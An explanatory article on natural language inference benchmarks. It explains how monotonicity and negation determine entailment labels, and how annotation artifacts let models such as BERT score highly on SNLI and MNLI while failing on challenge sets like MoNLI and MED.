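# Why high accuracy on natural language inference benchmarks can hide differences in how models use monotonicity and negation

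## Natural language inference, monotonicity and negation

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, contradiction means that it is false if the premise is true, and neutral means that it could be either. Researchers treat NLI as a general test of language understanding because the right label can depend on almost anything in the two sentences, such as a word's meaning, a quantifier or a tense, as well as on ordinary knowledge of the world.

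Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) included an example in their instructions to the people who wrote the data for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field."

- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may be old and there may be no stick.
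- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

These labels reflect what a sensible reader would accept, a looser standard than logical proof. Contradiction in particular depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both refer to the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences in each pair to a single photograph.

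### Three benchmarks and two ways to score them

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was collected using those instructions and holds 570,152 sentence pairs. Almost all the premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 literal descriptions of photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new sentences for each caption, one per label. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label. The official or "gold" label for these pairs is the one chosen by at least three of the five judges, counting the writer. Bowman and colleagues found that at least three judges agreed on 98% of the pairs they checked, and all five agreed on 58%.

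Captions describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, objected that this made talk of time, belief and possibility too rare to matter. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs. Its hypotheses were collected in much the same way, but its premises come from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so MNLI gives a "matched" score for those five and a "mismatched" score for the others. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both corpora to evaluate large language models.

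Adversarial NLI (ANLI) grew out of evidence that models were exploiting accidental patterns in datasets like these. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each writer a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a strong model would get wrong. Writers saw the model's answer immediately and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked that the writer's label was correct. The researchers ran three rounds, the second and third against stronger models that had trained on data from earlier rounds. The final dataset has about 163,000 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs, and every test pair is one that a model had got wrong. BERT, the model used in the first round, scored 91.3% on SNLI but zero on the first-round test, which contains only pairs it had already got wrong. Its score of about 29% on the tests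 from the other two rounds is more informative, because those writers were working against a different model. Random guessing would give 33%.

Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model's label matches the gold label. Two-class accuracy merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" in both the gold labels and the model's predictions. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and 12 of its 20 errors confuse neutral with contradiction. Its accuracy is 80% and its two-class accuracy is 92%. A model that always answers "non-entailment" scores 66% on SNLI, by Bowman and colleagues' count, compared with about a third for one that always gives the same answer under three labels. Two-class accuracy is useful because some training sets distinguish only two labels. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino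 and Freitas, 2024) converts three-class scores to two-class ones for this reason.

### Upward and downward monotone contexts

Some inferences in NLI come from replacing a phrase in a sentence with a broader or narrower one, and these are regular enough to write down as rules. For example, "I have brown sugar" entails "I have sugar", because brown sugar is a kind of sugar. The reverse inference fails, since the sugar might be white.

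Putting the same two phrases under "do not have" reverses the direction of the valid inference, even though "brown sugar" is still narrower than "sugar". "I do not have sugar" entails "I do not have brown sugar", but the converse fails because someone without brown sugar may still have white sugar.

The context is the sentence frame that the premise and hypothesis share, here "I do not have ...". The word pair is the two phrases that fill the gap, and the word-pair relation is whether the premise's term is narrower than, broader than, or unrelated to the hypothesis's term. A context is upward monotone if replacing a term with a broader one preserves truth, and downward monotone if replacing a term with a narrower one preserves truth.

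Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, state this as a property of functions. A context f takes a term X and returns a sentence f(X). Write X ⊑ Y when everything that is an X is also a Y, and write ⇒ for "entails". Then, for all terms X and Y:

- f is upward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(X) ⇒ f(Y);
- f is downward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(Y) ⇒ f(X).

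Arithmetic has the same distinction. Adding one to two numbers keeps their order, and changing the sign of both reverses it.

"Not" is the plainest operator that creates a downward context, but English has many others. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", adverbs such as "rarely", the preposition "without", and the "if" of a conditional. Determiners are more intricate because each has two arguments, the noun it attaches to and the predicate that follows, and the two can behave differently:

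| Determiner | First argument (noun) | Second argument (predicate) |
|---|---|---|
| some, many, several | upward | upward |
| every, each, all | downward | upward |
| no, few, at most five | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| exactly five | neither | neither |

So "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails both "Every young person bought a movie ticket", which has a narrower noun, and "Every person bought a ticket", which has a broader predicate. "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk", and "Few people bought a ticket" entails "Few people bought a movie ticket". In the contexts marked "neither", switching to a broader or narrower term does not guarantee entailment. For example, given "Exactly one man ran" and "Exactly one man ran quickly", neither sentence entails the other.

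A model cannot find all the downward contexts by searching for negation cues, meaning words or affixes such as "not", "no", "never" and "un-". "Every person" contains no such cue, yet "person" is in a downward context. A negation cue also doesn't guarantee a downward context, because each downward operator reverses the direction of inference, so two of them cancel out. In an example from Yanaka and colleagues, "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "all" makes the noun's position downward and "not" turns it upward again. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) explain that "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes" because "nobody" undoes the reversal that "without" introduces. To get the direction right, a reader has to know which operators affect a position and how many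 reversals they add up to.

### From context and word pair to label

For word pairs in a shared context, the label now follows from two facts. An upward context passes the word-pair relation on to the sentences unchanged. A downward context swaps narrower and broader. Neither kind of context turns unrelated terms into related sentences. Those rules, which MacCartney and Manning set out, fill in the whole table:

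| Context | Word-pair relation, premise to hypothesis | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Narrower to broader | I have brown sugar / I have sugar | Entailment |
| Upward | Broader to narrower | I have sugar / I have brown sugar | Non-entailment |
| Upward | Unrelated | I have a computer / I have a pomegranate | Non-entailment |
| Downward | Narrower to broader | I do not have brown sugar / I do not have sugar | Non-entailment |
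| Downward | Broader to narrower | I do not have sugar / I do not have brown sugar | Entailment |
| Downward | Unrelated | I do not have a computer / I do not have a pomegranate | Non-entailment |

Only two of the six combinations give entailment. The context alone never determines the label, and the word pair alone determines it only when the terms are unrelated. A model that treated every context as upward would still label four of the six combinations correctly. It would fail on the two downward combinations with related terms, giving the opposite of the correct label in both.

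The table has two labels instead of three because "narrower" and "broader" describe containment, and containment alone cannot show that two things exclude each other. "Stimpy is a cat" contradicts "Stimpy is a dog", whereas owning a computer neither implies nor rules out owning a pomegranate. Both pairs count as "unrelated" here, so both are labelled non-entailment. This is a second reason why studies of monotonicity tend to report two-class accuracy.

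The rules come from natural logic, a way of judging inferences from the wording of the sentences, without first translating them into a formal language. MacCartney and Manning trace it back to Aristotle's syllogisms, through the medieval scholastics and Leibniz. Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia contributed most to its modern form. Sánchez Valencia developed a monotonicity calculus in his 1991 Amsterdam dissertation, *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*. The calculus starts from the relation between two words and carries it up through the grammatical structure of the sentence, reversing it at every downward operator.

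MacCartney and Manning added relations of exclusion and built the result into a program, NatLog. It solved 70% of the single-premise problems in FraCaS, a small test suite arranged by semantic phenomenon, and missed only one in the section on quantifiers. On RTE3, a test with longer and more natural premises, it scored 59% on its own. Natural logic covers only a small part of what people infer from sentences, but it is precise about that part, which makes it useful for testing models.

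People do not follow the calculus perfectly either. Yanaka and colleagues had three workers judge each of 15,339 sentence pairs, and all three gave the label that the calculus predicts for only 22% of them. Human error explains only part of the disagreement, because workers could also reject a pair as unnatural, and some sentences were odd ("Tom doesn't live in yes"). Still, the disagreement is a reason to test models on pairs that people have checked, and the researchers kept only the unanimous pairs from this batch.

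### "Not" as an operator and "not" as a cue

So far, "not" has been an operator that reverses which inferences hold. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, reduce this use to a short procedure. It finds the relation between the two substituted words, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. For example, "dance" entails "move", so "not move" entails "not dance". The procedure is correct for their test sentences, where the replaced word is always within the scope of any "not", but it would give the wrong relation for "not all workers".

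"Not" can also work as a cue, a word that happens to occur with one label. This is likely in SNLI and MNLI because people wrote the hypotheses, and someone asked for a sentence that is definitely false given a premise can simply negate part of it. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs from MNLI. Three of the hypotheses contain a negation, and none of those three is an entailment. "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" and "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all" are contradictions, and the third, which says that housing money was "still not enough to solve the problem", is neutral. Six pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a model could learn to answer non-entailment whenever a hypothesis contains a negation, without working out what the negation applies to.

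A rule like this is a shortcut, meaning that it uses surface features that often give the right label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. This one does not need the premise. *Grounded Textual Entailment*, a 2018 paper on pairing SNLI sentences with their photographs, notes that a simple classifier can reach high accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, so the hypotheses must contain some clues to the label. Rozanova and colleagues cite earlier work by McCoy and Linzen in which models used negation markers to predict non-entailment even where the negation did not affect the label.

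A model that treats "not" as a logical operator and a model that treats it as a cue for non-entailment often give the same answer. Both will reject the entailment from "Two dogs are running" to "The dogs are not running". Their answers can differ when "not" appears in both sentences. "I do not have sugar" entails "I do not have brown sugar", which the first model will recognize, but the second will predict non-entailment.

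Suppose three models differ only on sentence pairs in which both sentences contain "not" and one has a narrower term where the other has a broader one. The first model correctly reverses the entailment relation between the two terms. The second ignores "not" and uses the relation unchanged. The third answers non-entailment whenever there is a negation. If half of the pairs are entailments, the models score 100%, 0% and 50% on them. But if these pairs make up only 100 of a benchmark's 10,000 examples, and the models give the same answers on the rest, the second model's overall accuracy is just one percentage point below the first's, and the third's is half a point below. Real benchmarks can contain even fewer such pairs: Geiger and colleagues found only 38 examples in SNLI with negation in both sentences. Differences this small are easy to miss among a model's other errors.

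## How often negation decides the label in SNLI, MNLI and RTE

A benchmark score can show whether a model uses "not" as an operator only if enough of the labels depend on it. Several researchers have counted negation and related operators in NLI benchmarks, and their figures for MNLI range from 4% to a third. They variously counted sentences, pairs or hypotheses, and did not all look for the same words. Even a high count doesn't show that many labels depend on negation, because a sentence can contain a negation that doesn't affect the label.

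### Counts of sentences, pairs and hypotheses

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic negation detector over SNLI, MNLI and RTE. RTE combines several small datasets from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges and has 5,767 pairs with only two labels, entailment and no entailment. The detector is a neural network trained on annotated Conan Doyle stories to mark negation cues, including affixes such as the "im-" of "impossible". On stories held out for testing, it found 92% of the cues, and 93% of the words it marked were cues.

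The detector found negation in 1.19% of SNLI's sentences, 7.16% of RTE's and 22.63% of MNLI's. Negation is more common in most general English, appearing in 27% of sentences in spoken conversations, 28% in books and 29% in film reviews, though only 9% in Wikipedia. SNLI has so little because captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what is missing from it.

These are shares of sentences, although one table caption in the paper calls them shares of pairs. The share of pairs is higher, because a pair contains negation if either sentence does. In SNLI, 1.19% is about 13,500 sentences, which means that between 1.2% and 2.4% of pairs contain negation, depending on how many have it in both sentences. The true figure is probably close to 2.4%, since Geiger and colleagues found only 38 SNLI pairs with negation in both sentences. In MNLI they found about 18,000 such pairs, or 4%.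 Even 4% overstates the share of pairs that test whether a model treats "not" as an operator, because the two negations may be unrelated.

Williams and colleagues used the output of an automatic parser to look for negation in the development sets, which researchers use for checks before the final test. They found it in 5% of SNLI pairs and 31% of MNLI pairs. Their SNLI figure is higher than the 2.4% that Hossain and colleagues' count allows, so either the two methods picked out different words or the development set is unusual.

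Negation is only one source of downward contexts. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, used a rule-based program to scan hypotheses for a wider range of operators, including quantifiers. The program flagged a hypothesis as "non-upward" if it found an operator that makes some position downward monotone or neither upward nor downward. It flagged 5.5% of hypotheses in SNLI's development set (551 of 9,986) and 33.3% in MNLI's matched development set (3,329 of 10,000).

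To measure the program's errors, Choi ran it on MED, the dataset that Yanaka and colleagues assembled from their checked pairs and from linguistics publications. The program got 542 of 5,382 items wrong (10.1%). It wrongly flagged 12.6% of the upward items and missed 8.8% of the others. The 12.6% rate can't apply to SNLI, because it would produce more than 1,100 false flags there, twice the total number of flags the program raised. If both rates applied to MNLI, the true share there would be about 26%. Choi also labelled 200 hypotheses by hand, and 90.5% of these labels matched the program's. Some of the mismatches involved words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity linguists still dispute. The program also ignores conditionals and comparatives, so it misses some operators.

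| What was counted | By whom | SNLI | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a negation cue | Hossain and colleagues | 1.19% | 22.63% | 7.16% |
| Pairs with negation anywhere | Williams and colleagues | 5% | 31% | – |
| Pairs with negation in both sentences | Geiger and colleagues | 38 pairs | about 18,000 pairs (4%) | – |
| Hypotheses with a non-upward operator | Choi | 5.5% | 33.3% | – |

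None of these counts isolates the pairs that the monotonicity rules decide, in which the premise and hypothesis share a context and differ in one term. *HELP* (2019), which presents a training set of such inferences, reports that benchmarks contain upward ones but rarely downward ones. Figures from Williams and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In MNLI, 1.2% of hypotheses differ from their premises by adding, replacing or moving a single word, and 0.9% by deleting words, so about 2% of the pairs have roughly the form of "I have brown sugar" and "I have sugar". If a third of those pairs involve a non-upward context, as in Choi's count of hypotheses, then the non-upward pairs make up less than 1% of MNLI. The same calculation for SNLI gives about 0.2%.

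Even test suites that specialists wrote by hand contain few monotonicity problems. Yanaka and colleagues found 93 among the 1,650 problems in the diagnostic set of GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, and 37 among the 346 in FraCaS.

### Negations that make no difference

Hossain and colleagues also took 100 pairs with negation from each benchmark and checked whether removing the negation would change the correct label. They called the negation "important" if it would and "unimportant" if it would not. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a shirtless man ("no shirt on") performing with a baton, and the hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton. The negation is unimportant because the entailment would still hold if he were wearing a shirt. The "not" is important in the pair "A fighter jet plane is landed outside" and "The fighter jet plane is not moving", which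 the SNLI annotators judged an entailment.

Of the negations in these samples, 48% were unimportant in SNLI, 76% in RTE and 52% in MNLI. In RTE the figure was about the same for both labels, but in the other two benchmarks it varied a great deal:

| Unimportant negations | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 38% | 24% | 93% | 48% |
| MNLI | 78% | 24% | 83% | 52% |

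Each sample had only 100 pairs, so the figures for single labels are approximate. But the difference between labels is large in both benchmarks, with a negation usually mattering for contradictions and hardly ever for neutral pairs.

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found similar problems in datasets for other language tasks. In the validation set of QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, 97.7% of the negations were unimportant. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, scored 0.93 on QNLI examples without negation and 0.91 on those with it, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.67 on examples where the negation was important, but the validation set has just 20 or so of these.

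### 4,500 new pairs with "not"

To test negation more directly, Hossain and colleagues took 500 random pairs from each benchmark and made three new versions of each, adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis, or both. This gave 1,500 new pairs per benchmark. Two people labelled each new pair independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

People had to label the new pairs because the original label does not determine the new ones. For example, "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" entails "The lot had been vacant". Negating one sentence gives a contradiction, and negating both gives an entailment again. "Two people are working on computers" also entails "Two people are near the computers", but negating both gives a neutral pair, because people who are not working on computers may still be near them.

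Hossain and colleagues tested BERT and two similar later models, XLNet and RoBERTa. They first trained each model on the original benchmark alone, then trained it again with 70% of the new pairs added, keeping the other 30% for testing. The ranges below run from the worst of the three models to the best.

| Accuracy (%) | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original development pairs | 66.1–75.8 | 89.9–91.6 | 83.2–87.9 |
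| Original development pairs with negation | 63.4–78.1 | 89.4–91.7 | 83.0–88.0 |
| All new pairs, original training | 57.6–62.5 | 44.4–51.9 | 63.9–66.7 |
| All new pairs, always giving the commonest label | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| Held-out new pairs, original training | 59.3–64.4 | 43.3–53.1 | 63.8–64.4 |
| Held-out new pairs, after training on the others | 83.8–88.2 | 69.1–75.3 | 66.4–70.4 |

The first two rows are nearly identical for SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa scored 87.9% on all of MNLI's matched development pairs and 88.0% on those with negation, but only 66.7% on the new pairs. Reporting a separate score for MNLI's own negated pairs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

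The new pairs are an imperfect test because 42% to 56% of the added negations were still unimportant in the samples that Hossain and colleagues checked. The labels are also uneven, with non-entailments making up 78.9% of the new RTE pairs and neutral pairs making up 56.5% of the new SNLI pairs. Some of the improvement after retraining may come from learning which answer is common, especially in RTE, where the retrained models scored only 5 to 9 points higher than they would have by always giving the same answer.

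On MNLI, retraining raised scores by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Hossain and colleagues took this as evidence that such models may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation, but their experiment is too small to support so broad a conclusion. The test had 450 pairs, so chance alone could easily move a score by two points, and the 1,050 added training pairs were about 0.3% of the MNLI training data. However, an equally small addition raised SNLI scores by 21 to 26 points, so the small share of added pairs can't fully explain the small gains on MNLI.

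### Negation as a clue to contradiction

Models could do well on MNLI's own negated pairs and badly on the new ones because negation in the benchmark is a good clue to the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its only features were the words and two-word sequences in each hypothesis (and, for MNLI, short strings of letters). It still chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI, 53.9% of MNLI matched and 52.3% of MNLI mismatched, while always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

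Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis, using ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI's development sets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but not on RTE. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

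Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts, and trace them to the habits of people writing quickly. An annotator can write a true sentence about a dog by calling it an animal, and a false one about a photograph by saying that nobody is there or that the person in it is asleep. "Nobody", "no", "never", "nothing" and "sleeping" are all strong signs of contradiction. No single word accounts for much of the effect, since none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions.

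Later work has found the same clues in SNLI. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in pairs labeled contradiction. The model ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4% when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main features that a hypothesis-only model used to recognize contradiction.

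Some newer datasets include a check for this problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models scored 21% to 29% without the premises, below the 33% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but the check is most informative when a model has trained on hypotheses from the same dataset and could have learned their patterns.

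A model given both sentences may use the premise even when a hypothesis-only classifier scores well on the same benchmark. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of the three full NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI matched, it scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. Some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, so shortcut use may not explain the whole gap. The model must also have been using the premises, because 72.7% is far above chance.

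Associating negation with contradiction helps a model even where Hossain and colleagues would call the negation important. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of MNLI's negated pairs are contradictions, and in Hossain and colleagues' sample, 76% of the negations in contradictions were important. Out of 100 negated pairs, that makes about 36 contradictions with an important negation. Only about a fifth of the negations in the other 52 pairs are important, which adds about 10. So more than three quarters of MNLI's important negations are in contradictions, where a model that makes this association will tend to give the right answer. The fraction is approximate because the two studies detected negation differently.

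A model can do even better by comparing the two sentences. Hossain and colleagues recorded whether each negated phrase had a counterpart in the other sentence, and whether that counterpart was also negated. In MNLI contradictions, 76% of the negations had a counterpart, but only 2% had a negated counterpart. In entailments, 39% had a counterpart and 26% had a negated counterpart. A simple rule based on these figures would be to predict contradiction when only one of two similar sentences is negated, and entailment when both are.

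This rule gives the right label for every version of the vacant-lot example, but it ignores the direction of entailment. It would accept the inference from "I do not have sugar" to "I do not have brown sugar" and also the invalid reverse inference. It would also wrongly find an entailment between "Two people are not working on computers" and "Two people are not near computers". Nearly 70% of the new SNLI pairs with two negations are neutral, and the three models scored only 41.8% to 47.2% on them. We would expect such scores from models using this rule, although Hossain and colleagues did not report which wrong labels the models chose.

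### How much accuracy a model can lose

The effect of all this on a benchmark score follows from a short calculation. Let *d* be the share of test items whose label depends on some feature. If a model's accuracy is *p* on those items and *q* on the rest, its overall accuracy is

*A* = *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *q*.

Suppose two models have the same *q*, but only one uses the feature. Their overall scores differ by *d* times the difference in *p*. Since *p* can't differ by more than 1, ignoring the feature lowers the overall score by at most *d*.

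A small advantage on the other items can cancel even that. Take a test of 10,000 items with *d* = 1%:

| | 100 items that depend on the feature | 9,900 other items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% (100 correct) | 90% (8,910 correct) | 90.10% |
| Model B | 0% (0 correct) | 91% (9,009 correct) | 90.09% |

Model B gets every relevant item wrong and finishes one correct answer behind.

The difference between these scores is too small to distinguish from chance variation. The SNLI test set and the matched MNLI test set each have about 10,000 items. For a random sample of that size, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The gap between A and B is 0.01 points, a thirtieth of that. Even an item-by-item comparison, which is more precise because both models answered the same questions, would not help here. A and B must disagree on at least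 199 items, the 100 that only A gets right and at least 99 that only B gets right, so the standard error of the difference is at least 0.14 points.

Negation counts give a rough idea of *d* for the real benchmarks. Between 2.4% and 5% of SNLI pairs contain negation, and about half of the negations are important, so a model that ignored negation completely would lose 1 to 3 points of accuracy. In RTE, where one pair can include several sentences, up to 20% of pairs could contain negation. A quarter of those negations are important, so the loss would be at most 5 points.

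In MNLI, by contrast, a model that skipped every "not" could lose about 15 points, an obvious drop, if 31% of pairs contain negation and 48% of the negations are important. But a model that uses negation as a clue to contradiction avoids most of that loss, because the important negations outside contradictions affect only about 3% of MNLI pairs, and the rule for two negated sentences would handle some of those. The estimate of under 1% applies to the monotonicity rules themselves, as in the case of models A and B.

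Trained models show the same effect. Román Jaimes retrained ELECTRA-Small on pairs that kept a suspicious hypothesis but altered the premise to change the label. The model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%, but the share of cases where it labeled both the original and the altered pair correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar trade-off on MNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The groups are very uneven in size. The training data has 11,158 contradictions with one of these words, by the count in *Mind the GAP* (2024), but only 1,521 entailments with one, or 0.7% of all training pairs.

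Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with ordinary training and with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. In the runs they stopped early, ordinary training was 1.4 points more accurate overall (82.8% against 81.4%) but almost 12 points less accurate on the worst group (66.0% against 77.7%). *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, with ordinary training, the worst group is usually the neutral pairs with a negation word, as one would expect if BERT treats such words as evidence of contradiction.

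## Models trained on SNLI and tested on negated sentences

A model that ignored "not" would lose only a few points on SNLI, so its SNLI score can't show whether it handles negation correctly. Geiger and colleagues therefore built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a challenge set, which is a test set whose labels depend on one chosen phenomenon.

### 2,678 pairs that differ in one noun

To make a pair, the researchers took a random sentence from SNLI's training data, chose a noun in it and looked the noun up in WordNet, a database that records which words are broader or narrower than others. They kept a substitute only if it also appeared in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was grammatical and coherent. They did this by hand and corrected spelling mistakes.

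Each substitution gave two pairs, one in each direction. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second, because anyone holding a flower is holding a plant. The reverse pair is neutral, because children who are not holding flowers might still be holding ferns. Without "not", the two labels would be swapped.

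In 1,202 of the 2,678 pairs, the noun is within the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476, no downward operator affects it. Half the pairs in each group are entailments and half are neutral. Because the sentences and the substituted nouns all come from SNLI, a model trained on SNLI can't fail just because the vocabulary or style is new to it.

### The best SNLI model did worst under "not"

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI. CBOW adds up a sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also matches words in one sentence with words in the other. BERT learned from a large amount of general text before its SNLI training.

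| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MoNLI without negation | MoNLI under "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

The models rank in the same order in the first two columns but not in the third. BERT beat ESIM by 2.9 points on SNLI but trailed it by 37 points under "not".

A model that could not tell which noun was narrower, or that guessed whenever it met a negation, would get about half of these pairs right. BERT got 2.2% right, or about 26 of 1,202. The pairs come from 601 substitutions, so for at least 575 of them BERT was wrong in both directions, accepting the invalid inference and rejecting the valid one. To be wrong that reliably, it must have distinguished the narrower noun from the broader one and used that information the wrong way round. Its 94.4% accuracy on the other pairs suggests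 that it had learned that a sentence with a narrower noun entails the same sentence with a broader one, and that it kept applying this rule when "not" was present.

If a model ignored "not" completely, its accuracy on sentences with "not" should be about 100% minus its accuracy on sentences without it. For BERT that would be 5.6%, close to the actual 2.2%. For ESIM it would be 13.4%, far below the actual 39.4%, so "not" changed many of ESIM's answers. ESIM still got fewer than half of the sentences with "not" right. The comparison is rough because the two halves of MoNLI use different sentences.

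Adding MNLI to the training data made almost no difference, even though far more of its pairs than SNLI's have negation in both sentences. Very few of those pairs seem to involve a downward inference. Yanaka and colleagues searched MNLI's training data for downward inferences and found 77, or about one pair in 5,000. About 1,700 other pairs had "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most did not involve a downward inference.

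Larger models trained on SNLI fail in the same way. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI and tested them on 200 of MoNLI's negated pairs. Both scored 6.0%.

### Other downward operators

MoNLI's only downward operator is "not". Yanaka and colleagues had already tested a wider range of downward operators in MED. The change is in a downward context in 3,270 of its pairs, an upward context in 1,820, and neither in 292. About three quarters of the pairs come from crowd workers, who rewrote a marked part of a sentence to make it more specific. MED has two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

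| Accuracy (%) | Trained on | Upward | Downward | All of MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 | 48.0 |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| BERT | MNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 44.7 |

BiMPM and ESIM are less than a point apart overall, but ESIM is 18 points better on upward pairs and 12 points worse on downward ones. Models that did better on upward pairs generally did worse on downward ones, as expected if they treated every context as upward. The clearest case is BERT trained on MNLI, which scored 22.8% on downward pairs. Always answering "non-entailment" would have scored 37%, so excessive caution about entailment can't explain BERT's result.

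Yanaka and colleagues also looked at pairs with "few", which account for 148 of the 394 pairs that every model got wrong. When the researchers deleted "few" or replaced it with "a few", which creates an upward context, BERT's answers stayed the same.

However, most of MED's downward pairs add or remove words, so a model could score badly on them either by treating every context as upward or by assuming that a longer sentence entails a shorter one. Pairs with "or" separate these two errors. "Every man sang" entails the longer sentence "Every man sang or danced", and BERT trained on MNLI got only 4.2% of such upward pairs right. It got 80.4% right in downward contexts, where dropping one of the alternatives is valid. BERT therefore seems to have relied on length for these pairs. On downward pairs that depend on the relation between two words, as MoNLI's do, it scored 46.1%, which is well below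 its 81.0% on the matching upward pairs but far above zero.

BERT trained on SNLI was also less consistent on MED than on MoNLI, scoring close to 50% in both directions. The MED results support the finding that these models handle downward contexts badly, but the near-total reversal on MoNLI may depend on sentences that closely resemble those in SNLI.

### A gap in the data or in the model?

These failures might say more about the training data than about the models. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two reasons why a model might fail a challenge set. Its training data may have lacked the relevant examples, or the model may be unable to learn the phenomenon. To tell these apart, they fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a small number of challenge examples and then test it on both the original benchmark and the challenge set.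 There are three main outcomes:

- The model does well on both, which points to a gap in the original data.
- Neither score changes much, which points to a weakness in the model.
- The original score falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way or that the challenge set covers only a narrow part of the phenomenon.

One challenge set adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses. ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on just 100 examples, so the problem was easy to fix.

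Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalization is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalization. By that standard, MoNLI is hardly a fair test of a model trained only on SNLI, because so few SNLI pairs have negation in both sentences.

The MoNLI researchers fine-tuned their four models on 1,002 of the negated pairs and kept 200 for testing. A random split would have let a model memorize that "not plants" entails "not flowers", for example, so they split the pairs so that no substituted noun appeared in both the training and test sets. To succeed, a model had to learn that negation reverses the direction of entailment and apply this to nouns it had never seen reversed. For each model, they report the version with the best average of its SNLI and MoNLI scores.

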